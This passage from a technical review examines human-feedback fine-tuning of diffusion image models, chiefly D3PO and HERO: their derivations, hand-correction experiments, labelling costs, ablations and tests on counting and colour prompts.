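KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ works as in DPO. Yang and colleagues give the solution as $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Q^*/\beta)$, so that $Q^*=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting this into the preference formula removes the unknown action value and leaves a loss for a single step:

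$$L_t=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^w_{t-1}\mid z^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^w_{t-1}\mid z^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^l_{t-1}\mid z^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^l_{t-1}\mid z^l_t,c)}\right)\right]$$

The program now needs to hold only one step from each trajectory in memory at a time.

### One verdict for every step

A person judges only the finished images, so the loss needs a rule for comparing the steps that produced them. Yang and colleagues assume that if an image is preferred, every step that led to it was better than the corresponding step for the rejected image. They compare this to game-playing programs that give every move in a won game a reward of 1 and every move in a lost game a reward of −1. They say this multiplies the use of the data by the number of steps, but it adds no information, because all 20 training signals come from the same judgement.

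The verdict will sometimes be wrong for a particular step. Early steps might form five good fingers that later steps spoil, and the loss would then discourage both. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, point out that the value of a half-finished latent is the average reward of all the images it could become, and the finished image is one random sample from these. They found pairs of latents whose estimated ranking, based on two automatic scorers, was the reverse of the ranking of their finished images. Over many pairs such errors should largely average out, since good steps lead to preferred images more often than bad ones do. With few pairs they may not, so the assumption probably makes the method need more judgements.

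### The missing constant

The formula for the best policy has a second problem. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Q^*/\beta)$ does not generally do so. If every action had the value $\beta\log 2$, for example, the total would be 2. The correct solution divides by a normalising constant:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)\right]$$

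The proof in the paper's appendix omits $Z(s)$. It rewrites the objective as the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Q^*/\beta)$, then sets the two equal because the smallest possible divergence is zero. But that minimum is zero only when both are probability distributions.

With the constant restored, the difference between the action values is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^w\mid s^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w\mid s^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^l\mid s^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l\mid s^l)}+\beta\log\frac{Z(s^w)}{Z(s^l)}$$

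The last term is zero if both trajectories are in the same state. In ordinary DPO they always are, because the state is just the prompt, which both outputs share. In D3PO, the images in a comparison share the prompt and the initial noise, but the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so their latents differ after the first step. The last term is therefore certain to be zero only at the first of the 20 steps.

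$Z(s)$ is large when a latent is likely to produce a good image. If the preferred image came from a more promising latent, the loss attributes that advantage to the step taken from it, even if the step was ordinary. Ren and colleagues found a related fault in the gradient. When the network responds to small weight changes in nearly the same way at both latents, part of the update points towards the rejected image.

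They fix this by drawing both candidates for the next latent from the same current latent, which also makes the constant cancel. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a similar approach, using the best and worst of a pool of candidates. But both methods need rankings of half-finished latents and get them from a trained model, which brings back the reward model that D3PO was meant to avoid.

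D3PO works better in practice than its derivation suggests. Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against several automatic scorers in turn. On an aesthetic scale, the original model averaged 5.79, D3PO 6.46 and the corrected method 6.66. On ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences, they averaged 0.65, 0.95 and 1.20 respectively. On PickScore, D3PO did slightly better than the corrected method. Yang and colleagues had earlier used automatic scores in place of a person, telling D3PO only which of two images scored higher. D3PO's results were close to those of methods that used the scores directly.

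### The hand test

For the hand test, Yang and colleagues generated images in sets of seven from the same initial noise. A person marked the images with deformed hands, and D3PO treated every unmarked image as better than every marked one, with no ranking inside either group. Each of the five rounds used 1,000 images. After each round, the fine-tuned model became the reference for the next, so $\beta$ limited how far the model moved in one round but not over all five.

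A set of seven images with $k$ normal hands contains $k(7-k)$ pairs of a normal and a deformed hand, so seven labels can yield up to 12 pairs, but they yield none if every hand is deformed. Hiranaka and colleagues measured a base success rate of 11.9% for the same prompt and model. At that rate, about 41% of sets would contain no normal hand if the images were independent, and the shared initial noise probably makes such sets more common. The early rounds therefore yield the fewest pairs.

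Hiranaka and colleagues give D3PO's final rate as 33.3%, which means two thirds of the hands were still deformed. Their own method, HERO, reached a similar rate with fewer judgements. The size of D3PO's improvement is approximate, because the 11.9% and the 33.3% come from different research groups and "normal" was a matter of personal discretion.

In the sample images, Yang and colleagues observe that most hands after training have an ordinary open-fingered pose, and that five-fingered hands are more common. The model may have improved partly by avoiding difficult poses, which would raise the success rate but reduce variety. The test also used only one prompt, so it gives no evidence about hands in other scenes, such as people cooking or playing the piano.

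Yang and colleagues ran a second test on more varied pictures. They used a tagging program to turn each of 442 character illustrations from anime games into a prompt. They then generated images with Anything v5, a model for anime characters, and marked figures with the wrong number of limbs or badly proportioned heads. The share of deformed figures fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The method can thus work on another model and across several hundred prompts, at least when the fault is similar in all of them.

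### Matching the prompt

Yang and colleagues also tried to make images follow their prompts more closely, using eight times as many judgements as they had for correcting hands. In each of ten rounds, they generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts, and 16 evaluators chose between them. At five seconds a choice, the 40,000 judgements would take about 56 hours in total, or three and a half hours per evaluator.

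They then compared four models on 300 prompts, with five new raters judging which image best matched the text. The raters chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, where an even split would give each model 25%.

| Model | Human preference | CLIP score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.7% | 30.7 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred images only | 11.0% | 31.0 | 0.08 |
| Reward Weighted, which uses a reward model | 18.7% | 31.5 | 0.17 |
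| D3PO | 55.7% | 31.9 | 0.27 |

Raters saw no improvement from training only on the preferred images, which suggests that the rejected images provided much of the useful information. Yang and colleagues note that D3PO's images also became more attractive, so some of its advantage may come from raters finding it hard to ignore appearance when judging how well an image fits its description.

This test used more judgements mainly because it had no single fault to correct. All 5,000 judgements of hands concerned the same prompt and the same question, whereas the prompts here came from a pool of 10,000, so each received about four judgements on average. Knowing which picture is the better "alien in banana suit" does little to help the model draw a medieval temple in a jungle. Showing images two at a time also produces fewer comparisons. A thousand images yield at most 500 pairs this way, but can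 yield about 1,700 in sets of seven. And when both images miss half of a long prompt, the choice between them may be close to arbitrary.

The lack of a reward model also matters more here. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a reward model can generalise to new prompts and serve for several rounds of fine-tuning, whereas a method like D3PO needs preference data for each round. Yang and colleagues did not report a run with fewer judgements, so the task may need fewer than the 40,000 they used. Even so, 40,000 is only about a twentieth of the number used for Diffusion-DPO.

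### Asking about uncertain images

SEIKO, from Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, keeps the reward model and tries to reduce the number of images that need scores. In each round it generates images, obtains their scores and fits a reward estimate $\hat r$ to all the scores so far. It also computes an uncertainty bonus $\hat g$, which is large for images unlike any it has seen scored. Fine-tuning then looks for the distribution of images $p$ that maximises

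$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\hat r(x)+\hat g(x)\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_{i-1})$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution and $p_{i-1}$ is the previous round's. The bonus moves the model towards images that might be good but that nobody has checked. If they turn out to be poor, the next reward estimate takes this into account. The two penalties discourage the model from wandering off into images that no longer look natural. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, real feedback only goes into fitting the reward estimate, and fine-tuning can then consult that estimate as often as it needs to.

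In the image test, Uehara and colleagues used 15,360 scores over four rounds to make pictures of animals more attractive. The better version of SEIKO reached an average aesthetic score of 8.17, compared with 7.22 when all the scores were collected at the start. Collecting scores in rounds was not enough on its own, since doing so without the bonus or the penalty for leaving the previous model gave only 6.24.

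These scores came from the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small network trained on more than 400,000 human ratings. Hiranaka and colleagues cite SEIKO beside D3PO when they discuss the burden of online human feedback, but SEIKO's image test collected no feedback from people. A predictor is perfectly consistent and returns a number on a fine scale, while a person is less consistent and may only be able to say that a hand looks wrong. It remains untested whether SEIKO's savings would hold with human raters.

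### Hand detectors since D3PO

The original reason for doing without a reward model has also weakened, at least for hands. Burgess and colleagues built a detector for malformed bodies by giving existing vision-language models better instructions and a few labelled examples for each image they check. They measured it by F1, which combines the share of real faults found with the share of detections that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average F1 over five test sets was 0.560 without examples, 0.744 with a few hundred labelled images, and 0.817 with up to 5,000. A team could now label a few hundred hands and have such a detector score the rest. But about a quarter of the best version's detections were false, and a diffusion model trained on its output might learn to exploit its mistakes.

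Wang and colleagues trained a detector without any manual labels. They damaged photographs of real hands with a program designed to repair generated hands, which gave them 24,066 pairs, each with a good hand and a bad one. They used the detector's scores to fine-tune an image generator, and the hands it generated became more realistic.

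## HERO: correcting hands with about a thousand judgements

D3PO learns from each judgement only whether a hand looks normal. *Human-Feedback Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Online Diffusion Model Finetuning* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces HERO, which is designed to learn more from each judgement. HERO turns good-or-bad labels into graded rewards, and it starts each new batch of images from noise close to the noise that produced the images a person approved. On the prompt "1 hand", HERO raised the share of normal hands from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 labels. D3PO needed 5,000 labels to reach about the same level.

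### Labelling a batch and training the embedding

HERO works in rounds. In the hand test, each round begins with 128 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A person marks the good ones and picks the best of them, and every unmarked image counts as bad. The program saves each image's initial noise, its finished latent and the denoising steps in between. The base success rate is 11.9%, so the first batch contains about 15 good hands.

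The program then trains an embedding network, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The network reads the finished latent $z_0$ and produces 4,096 numbers, written $E(z_0)$. During training, a few extra layers $g$ condense these to 512. The loss compares three images at a time, the best one, another good one and a bad one:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\Big\{S\big(h^{\text{best}},h^{\text{good}}\big)-S\big(h^{\text{best}},h^{\text{bad}}\big)+\alpha,\;0\Big\}\right],\qquad h=g(E(z_0))$$

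The average is over pairs of one good and one bad image from the batch, and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.5. This triplet loss is meant to place good images closer to the best one than bad images are, by at least $\alpha$.

The paper describes $S$ as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, but this gives the formula the wrong sign. Suppose a good image has a similarity of 0.8 to the best image and a bad one has 0.1, as desired. The loss would be 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2, and training would push the similarities away from this arrangement. If $S$ is a distance, such as one minus the similarity, the same case gives 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the loss is zero. The researchers almost certainly used a distance, because otherwise the bad images would have ended up closest to the best one and earned the highest rewards, and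 the results below would be hard to explain.

Fifteen good and 113 bad images give nearly 1,600 such triplets, so the network has plenty of comparisons to train on.

### From labels to graded rewards

Once the program has trained the network on the batch, it scores every image in that batch by its similarity to the best one:

$$R(z_0)=\frac{E(z_0)\cdot E(z_0^{\text{best}})}{\lVert E(z_0)\rVert\,\lVert E(z_0^{\text{best}})\rVert}$$

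The best image scores 1. A good image that closely resembles it might score 0.9, a less similar good image 0.6, and a bad image 0.1 or less.

HERO's network has an easier task than a reward model because it only scores images that a person has just judged. Its layers have about 28 million weights, far too many for 128 labels to determine, but a network that memorised the labels could still correctly separate the good images from the bad ones.

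The finer grading among the good images is less certain, because the person chose one favourite and did not rank the rest. Their order comes from the network's tendency to give similar latents similar embeddings, so HERO in effect assumes that an image is better the more it resembles the favourite. For hands, this could reward the same pose or background as well as the right number of fingers, and a normal hand in an unusual position might get too low a reward.

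DDPO then uses the rewards to update a set of LoRA weights. To save time, HERO applies the update only to the last five denoising steps. On the hand task, where each image takes 20 steps, this cut one round of training from 595 seconds to 150. Hiranaka and colleagues found that five steps worked reasonably well. The overall layout of an image largely takes shape in the early steps, so this shortcut probably leaves more of the layout to the choice of initial noise.

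### Drawing the next batch from approved noise

The first batch starts from ordinary random noise. Every later batch starts from noise near that of the images the person approved in the previous round:

$$z_T\sim\beta\,\mathcal{N}\big(z_T^{\text{best}},\varepsilon^2 I\big)+\frac{1-\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}\big(z_T^{(i)},\varepsilon^2 I\big)$$

Here $z_T^{\text{best}}$ is the initial noise of the best image, and $z_T^{(1)}$ to $z_T^{(n)}$ are the initial noises of all $n$ good images. For each new image, the program uses the best image's noise with probability $\beta$ and otherwise uses the noise of a good image picked at random. It then adds fresh noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$. Hiranaka and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\varepsilon^2$ to 0.1, which gives the new noise a correlation of about 0.95 with the noise it came from.

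Reusing successful noise is reasonable because some seeds succeed much more often than others. But HERO's sampler also adds random noise at every denoising step, so similar starting points can still lead to different images. Although Hiranaka and colleagues prove that the finished latent retains some information about the initial noise, only an experiment can show whether noise near a good hand's starting point will produce another good hand.

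They also argue that the new noise stays close to the kind the model was trained on, but their proof covers only the first redraw, because it assumes that the approved noise was ordinary random noise. The argument is weaker after several rounds. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the initial noise consists of 16,384 numbers, and its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is almost always within two or three units of 128. One redraw increases the length to about 134. Unless the program scales the noise back down, a step the formula doesn't include, the length reaches about 172 by the ninth round. Fine-tuning may adapt the model to this increase, but the increase could also affect the images.

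Reusing noise also narrows the batch quickly. After the first round of the hand test, about 68 of the next 128 images start near one noise array. If the person's choices didn't depend on which earlier images the new ones came from, two images picked at random from the ninth round would have roughly a nine in ten chance of tracing back to the same first-round image. A preference for one kind of hand would make this happen sooner.

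### How much each part contributes

Hiranaka and colleagues tested versions of the reward design on the prompt "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water". They used 512 labels for each version and checked 200 images from each resulting model.

| Version | Reward for each image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 1 if good, 0 if bad | 0.78 |
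| No learned embedding | Similarity of raw latents to the good images | 0.76 |
| Similarity to all good images | Similarity of embeddings to their average | 0.82 |
| Full HERO | Similarity of embeddings to the best image | 0.91 |

With plain good-or-bad rewards, the method gained 38 percentage points, compared with 51 for full HERO. This version still drew its images from approved noise, so much of HERO's gain does not depend on the embedding network.

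Graded rewards accounted for the other 13 points. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that they help by separating images that are nearly the best from those that only just pass. This should matter more as training succeeds. When nine images in ten are good, a binary reward gives all nine the same score and leaves the model little to learn from, while a graded reward still scores some higher than others.

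A continuous grade based on similarity between raw latents did no better than the binary reward, so being continuous isn't enough to make a grade useful. Comparing learned embeddings instead raised the rate from 0.76 to 0.82, although with 200 images per version that gap could be chance. Comparing with the best image rather than the average added another nine points, which is less likely to be chance. The average of several different good images may not resemble any of them, while the best image gives the model a single target.

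The best pick is therefore more valuable than you would expect from the information it conveys. Choosing one of 15 good hands takes about ten seconds and conveys at most 3.9 bits. Labelling 20 more images would take the same time and, at a base success rate of 11.9%, convey about 10.5 bits.

These comparisons cover one prompt, on which the plain model succeeded 40% of the time. Hiranaka and colleagues did not repeat them on hands, so it isn't clear which part of HERO accounts for its advantage over D3PO there. A batch with only 15 good images gives the embedding network fewer good examples to learn from, but it also makes reusing their noise more valuable.

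They tested the noise mixture on another prompt, "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box", with three runs for each setting. When every new image started near the best image's noise ($\beta=1$), the final success rate averaged 70.8%, but it varied widely between runs in the early rounds. With this setting, training can settle on a single flawed image. Drawing equally from all the good images ($\beta=0$) reached a similar rate with less of this risk. The middle setting, $\beta=0.5$, had the highest rate, averaging 75.0% in the main test of that prompt. The standard deviation across three evaluators was 13 points, so its lead of about four points is weak evidence that it is better.

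Hiranaka and colleagues also tried ordinary random noise in every round and concluded from the comparison that reusing approved noise makes fine-tuning more efficient.

### The hand test

To compare HERO with D3PO, Hiranaka and colleagues used the same prompt and number of denoising steps. To count as normal, a hand had to have exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. HERO ran for nine rounds of 128 images. The reported rates, apart from D3PO's, are averages over eight random seeds, with 128 images per seed.

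| Method | Human judgements | Normal hands |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 11.9% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | None | 7.5% |
| DreamBooth | Four picks from the first batch | 28% |
| D3PO | 5,000 labels | 33.3% |
| HERO | 1,152 labels and nine best picks | 34.2% |

Rewording the prompt reduced the share of normal hands by more than a third. The new prompt, written by GPT-4, described a beautifully detailed hand "with five fingers", lifelike skin and a softly blurred background. The image model evidently could not follow a written instruction about the number of fingers.

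DreamBooth is a more interesting comparison. It fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject and links the subject to an invented word, which can then be used in new prompts to generate that subject. Here it was trained on the four best hands from the first batch of images, so a person had to look through only that batch. It improved results by 16 percentage points, compared with HERO's 22. Hiranaka and colleagues note that DreamBooth has many settings and that further tuning might improve it. Its images were less varied than HERO's on this task, but it looks like the better choice for someone who has only a minute to judge images.

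HERO and D3PO scored less than a percentage point apart, a difference too small to show which is better on about a thousand images. The D3PO figure comes from the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues, so different people judged the two methods. A slightly different standard would change the number of labels HERO needed to match D3PO.

The saving also depends on how one counts the best picks. Hiranaka and colleagues say that HERO is over four times as efficient, which is the ratio of 5,000 to 1,152. They also estimate that choosing the best of a large batch takes as long as about 20 ordinary labels. Nine picks then count as 180 labels, which brings the total to 1,332 and makes HERO about 3.75 times as efficient.

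The two figures also measure different things. HERO's final images come from the fine-tuned model and from noise drawn near previously approved noise, while D3PO changes only the model. HERO's success rate of 34.2%, which still leaves about two thirds of hands wrong, might be lower if its model started from ordinary random noise.

### Labelling time and waiting time

Hiranaka and colleagues timed the evaluators at about half a second per label and about ten seconds for picking the best of 128 images. Nine rounds then take

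$$1{,}152\times0.5+9\times10=666\text{ seconds}$$

or about 11 minutes. At the same pace, D3PO's 5,000 labels would take about 42 minutes, so HERO saves roughly half an hour of one person's attention.

The person can't do the 11 minutes of labelling in one sitting, because each batch depends on the previous round of training. They label for a little over a minute, then wait about two and a half minutes while the model trains. Nine rounds of training take about 22 minutes, so the total is at least 34 minutes, not counting image generation. Without the five-step shortcut, training alone would take an hour and a half.

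Half a second is also very little time to count fingers. Most bad hands in an early batch are probably obvious at a glance, but the person could miss a subtle sixth finger. Such a mistake does more damage in HERO than in a large dataset, because the program immediately draws new noise from near the faulty image. If that image was the person's favourite, half of the next batch starts there.

Fine-tuning isn't worth the labelling time for someone who needs only a few good hands. At a success rate of 11.9%, a person looks through about 8.4 images to find a normal hand. Fine-tuning raises the rate to 34.2%, which reduces this to about 2.9 images. At half a second per image, that saves less than three seconds per good hand, so it would take about 240 good hands to make up for the 11 minutes of labelling, not counting the good ones that turn up during training.

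### When the model rarely succeeds

Hiranaka and colleagues state that HERO assumes the model can already produce some acceptable images. The triplet loss, the reward and the noise mixture all require at least one good image. If a batch has none, the person has to look at another batch before training can begin.

For hands this is hardly a concern, since a first batch of 128 is practically certain to contain some normal ones. Now suppose the base success rate is 1% and the batch has 64 images, the size used in HERO's other tests. The chance of finding no good image is

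$$0.99^{64}\approx0.53$$

There is another 34% chance of finding exactly one good image. That image is then both the best image and the only good one, so the entire next batch starts near its noise, whatever the value of $\beta$. The embedding network also has no second good image to compare with it. Training can continue, but it depends completely on that one image and risks the instability seen in the black-cat test.

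At a success rate of 1%, labelling a larger first batch can solve this problem. About 300 images give a 95% chance of at least one success and take two and a half minutes to check. At 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 images and 25 minutes, more than twice the labelling time of the entire hand test.

Uehara and colleagues designed SEIKO to seek out unfamiliar images, because the best images may be improbable under the starting model. HERO instead concentrates on images similar to those already judged good. This saves labels when the first batch contains suitable images, but it gives HERO little means of finding a better kind of image. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), lists this trade-off between exploring and exploiting among the main obstacles to practical use, along with unstable training when rewards are sparse.

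### Diversity and the need for saved noise

Hiranaka and colleagues measured diversity with CLIP embeddings of the images. For a batch of $N$ images with embeddings $e_1,\ldots,e_N$, the score is

$$D=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The diversity score is zero if all the embeddings point in the same direction and rises as the images become less alike. After HERO's training, the score was slightly lower than for the original model, and it tended to fall over successive rounds. HERO's images were generally more varied than DreamBooth's, with exceptions on two of the five tasks. General image quality did not seem to suffer. On ImageReward, the automatic scorer, HERO beat the other methods in three of the five tasks, although nobody had asked the evaluators to consider beauty.

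Diversity fell only slightly, even though HERO favours images resembling a single favourite and reuses their noise. The fresh noise added during sampling probably helps. CLIP is also a coarse measure of diversity, because its embeddings mainly capture what a picture shows. Images of open palms seen from the front could score well if skin tone and background varied, although a user would notice that the model had stopped drawing fists.

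This loss of variety is partly deliberate, because HERO gives an acceptable image a lower reward if it looks unlike the best one. The guidance method of Yoon and colleagues instead aims, at least in principle, to keep all acceptable images in their original proportions. HERO's clipping limits the size of each update, but its training has no penalty for moving far from the original model over many rounds.

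People may also change their minds as they work. Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, note that users often discover what they want by generating pictures and revising their request. They list reduced diversity and the effort of interaction among the drawbacks of adapting diffusion models to people. With HERO, a person can choose a different kind of favourite in any round, but only from the images in that round's batch. The next batch starts only from the latest good images, so a type of picture that disappears in one round is unlikely to return later.

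The saved noise also makes the result less convenient to use, because reproducing the reported performance requires both the LoRA weights and the noise of the approved images. Each noise array takes only about 64 kilobytes at ordinary precision, but it fits only one image size and doesn't work with a model whose latents have a different shape. The hand test did not separately measure how well the LoRA weights perform with random seeds, which is how people usually generate images. Hiranaka and colleagues used saved noise even when they tested the fine-tuned models on new prompts for safety and scenery preferences.

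### Later research

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of HERO or a direct successor for newer image models. A replication would be fairly easy, because Hiranaka and colleagues have released the code, it runs on a single GPU, and the labelling takes minutes. The most useful additions would be to test the fine-tuned model with ordinary random noise and to run D3PO with the same judges.

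Like DDPO, HERO gives the same reward to every denoising step it trains, a weakness that later work has addressed. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) generates several images that branch from a shared part of the denoising process, then compares images within a branch. Differences between them show how much the steps after the split contributed. In its experiments, this improved the match between prompts and images while preserving diversity. The method could in principle use human labels, but a person would have to judge the images in every branch.

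It is also unclear how much HERO gains from collecting its labels in rounds alone. As He and colleagues explain, judgements gathered before training become less relevant as the model diverges from the one that produced the judged images. HERO avoids this by collecting judgements only on images from the current model. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that online methods may be the better choice when preference data are limited, but leaves controlled comparisons to future research. HERO's ablations all collected labels in rounds, so they can't show how much this helps.

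The clearest recent evidence comes from language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a system that learned from choices as they arrived needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. It also used its reward model's uncertainty estimates to choose which answers to compare. HERO has no equivalent, and a person has to judge every image in the batch, including the many that are obviously wrong.

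## Counting, colour and spatial relations with 512 judgements

For the hand test, an image only had to show a normal hand. Hiranaka and colleagues also tried HERO on four prompts with several requirements each, such as a single blue rose in a vase. With 512 good-or-bad labels per prompt, less than half the number used for hands, success rates rose from about 40% to between 75% and 99.5%. Some of the less demanding methods they tried did nearly as well on two of the prompts. Their tests don't show that the model learned to count.

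### What the four tasks required

The paper describes these tasks as counting and reasoning. Counting means producing the right number of objects. Reasoning here means giving an object the right colour or texture and the right relation to other things, such as sitting inside a box, rather than working through a problem. The tasks also test whether the scene could exist in the real world (feasibility) and whether an object such as a box could serve its purpose (functionality). An image succeeds only if it meets every condition for its prompt.

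| Prompt | Conditions for success |
|---|---|
| "photo of one blue rose in a vase" | The flower is a rose, it is blue, there is only one, and it is in a vase |
| "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box" | There is one black cat, sitting in the box in a possible pose, no part of its body passes through the cardboard, and the box could work as a box |
| "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water" | The subject is the flower and not the figure from Greek myth, and the reflection matches what is in the scene |
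| "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window" | The view is through a train window, the viewer's own train is not visible from outside, and any other trains or rails are usable and not set for a collision |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed in different ways on each prompt. It often left out the vase or the window frame, drew the cat's body passing through the side of the box, or gave the flower a reflection that didn't match.

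### The results

HERO ran for eight rounds of 64 images on each prompt. Three people each trained a separate model from a different random seed, then judged 64 images from every method. One comparison method used a longer prompt that GPT-4 wrote when asked to "enhance" the original. Another was DreamBooth, trained on the four images the person liked best in the first batch.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | HERO |
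|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 0.354 ± 0.020 | 0.479 ± 0.030 | 0.479 ± 0.085 | 0.807 ± 0.115 |
| Black cat | 0.422 ± 0.092 | 0.365 ± 0.134 | 0.453 ± 0.142 | 0.750 ± 0.130 |
| Narcissus | 0.406 ± 0.077 | 0.276 ± 0.041 | 0.854 ± 0.092 | 0.912 ± 0.007 |
| Mountains | 0.412 ± 0.063 | 0.938 ± 0.022 | 0.922 ± 0.059 | 0.995 ± 0.007 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the three people. Each person had their own seed, so the spread reflects differences in both judgement and training. For the rose, the three people's rates for the untouched model were only about two points apart, which suggests they applied similar standards, so the larger spread after HERO's training probably comes from the training.

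At the pace timed in the hand test, 512 labels and eight best picks take about five minutes. Each good-or-bad label also carries more information than it did for hands, with 0.94 to 0.98 bits at a base success rate of 35% to 42%, compared with 0.53 bits at the 11.9% rate for hands. The first batch of 64 would contain about 23 good roses, so HERO had plenty of approved images from the start.

### How large HERO's lead is

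HERO had the highest average on all four prompts, and Hiranaka and colleagues report the same trend for each of the three evaluators. HERO beat the best alternative in the table by 33 percentage points for the rose, 30 for the cat and about six for each of the other two prompts.

For the mountains, six points is the difference between one failure and twelve in 192 images. That is probably a real improvement, but the rewritten prompt needed no labels. It mentioned the frame of the train window and the reflections in the glass, which the original model tended to leave out. Rewriting was much less useful elsewhere. It lowered the success rate for the cat and the narcissus, even though the new narcissus prompt specified a "narcissus flower", which should have ruled out the mythological figure.

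This was also a weak test of rewriting. GPT-4 was asked to enhance the prompt but was not told the conditions for success, and Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore prompt engineering. A person giving 512 labels could instead have tried eight rewrites, judged 64 images from each and kept the best rewrite.

DreamBooth's result on the narcissus depended heavily on the choice of prompts. It needs one prompt for training, one for the general class of object and one for generating images. Hiranaka and colleagues tried eight combinations, with success rates from 0.43 to 0.96, and five of them scored higher than HERO's 0.912. For the main comparison they chose a combination that had scored 0.95 in this trial, because its images looked good and its prompts were closest to those in the original DreamBooth work, but there it averaged 0.854. DreamBooth's score differed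 by about ten points between two tests with the same prompts, so HERO's lead of about six points in the main comparison is too small to rank the two methods reliably.

Adding the spring and the reflection back into the prompt at generation time gave the lowest score, 0.43. With the same training prompts, the short prompt "[V] narcissus", where [V] is the invented word, scored 0.94. The four training pictures apparently conveyed the scene better than the words did.

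For the rose and the cat, DreamBooth also used short prompts, "[V] flower" and "[V] cat". These left out the number, the colour, the vase and the box, so the model had to learn these from four pictures. The combinations were tried only on the narcissus, and a fuller prompt might have helped or hurt on the other tasks.

The evaluators had also trained the HERO and DreamBooth models, and the paper does not mention hiding which method made each image. This matters little for the rose, since anyone can see whether there are two flowers, but more for the cat, where the evaluators had to decide whether a pose was possible and a box usable. As in the hand test, HERO's scores also depend partly on the saved noise.

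### When a general reward works against the request

A user could also avoid labelling by training on PickScore, the reward model built from more than half a million choices. Hiranaka and colleagues ran DDPO with PickScore's scores for 50 rounds, keeping HERO's other training settings, and checked 200 images for each prompt.

| Method | Blue rose | Black cat | Narcissus | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
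| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.354 | 0.422 | 0.406 | 0.412 |
| DDPO with PickScore | 0.710 | 0.555 | 0.615 | 0.375 |
| HERO | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.912 | 0.995 |

PickScore doubled the success rate for the rose without any new human labels. It scored ten points lower than HERO, but HERO's results varied by more than that between evaluators, so the evidence for its advantage on this prompt is weaker than the four-task table suggests. PickScore didn't help on the mountains. The drop from 0.412 to 0.375 is small enough to be chance, but fifty rounds of training with a suitable reward should have produced a better result.

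A short calculation shows how a sensible general reward can fail on a particular request. Suppose training makes each image more likely in proportion to $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the training. If $s$ is the share of successful images, then at the start of training

$$\frac{ds}{d\eta}=s(1-s)\left(\bar r_{\text{success}}-\bar r_{\text{failure}}\right)$$

The two averages are the mean rewards of the images that meet the conditions and of those that don't. Success rises only if the first is higher. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people usually prefer a landscape with no window in the way. PickScore depends partly on the prompt, but if a clear view gains more reward for its looks than it loses for the missing window, the bracket is negative and training removes windows.

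For the rose, the two goals mostly agree, since a single blue rose in a vase is both what the user wanted and an attractive picture. Before using a general reward, it's worth checking whether it gives higher scores to images a person would accept. A few dozen labels would be enough to spot a serious conflict.

### Whether the model learned to count

HERO's training on the rose used a single prompt, in which the number was one, so nothing in the training distinguished "one" from "two" or "three". The model could therefore have succeeded by learning to draw a single blue flower in a vase, whatever the number in the prompt. HERO's reward encourages this because it measures how closely an image resembles the person's favourite.

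To find out, someone would have to change the number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, devised a suitable test for image models in general. They generate two images from the same initial noise, with prompts that differ only in the number, and check whether the larger number produces more objects. If $n(c)$ is the number of objects that appear when the prompt specifies $c$, their measure is

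$$\text{order}=\Pr\left[n(c')>n(c)\;\middle|\;n(c')\neq n(c)\right],\qquad c<c'$$

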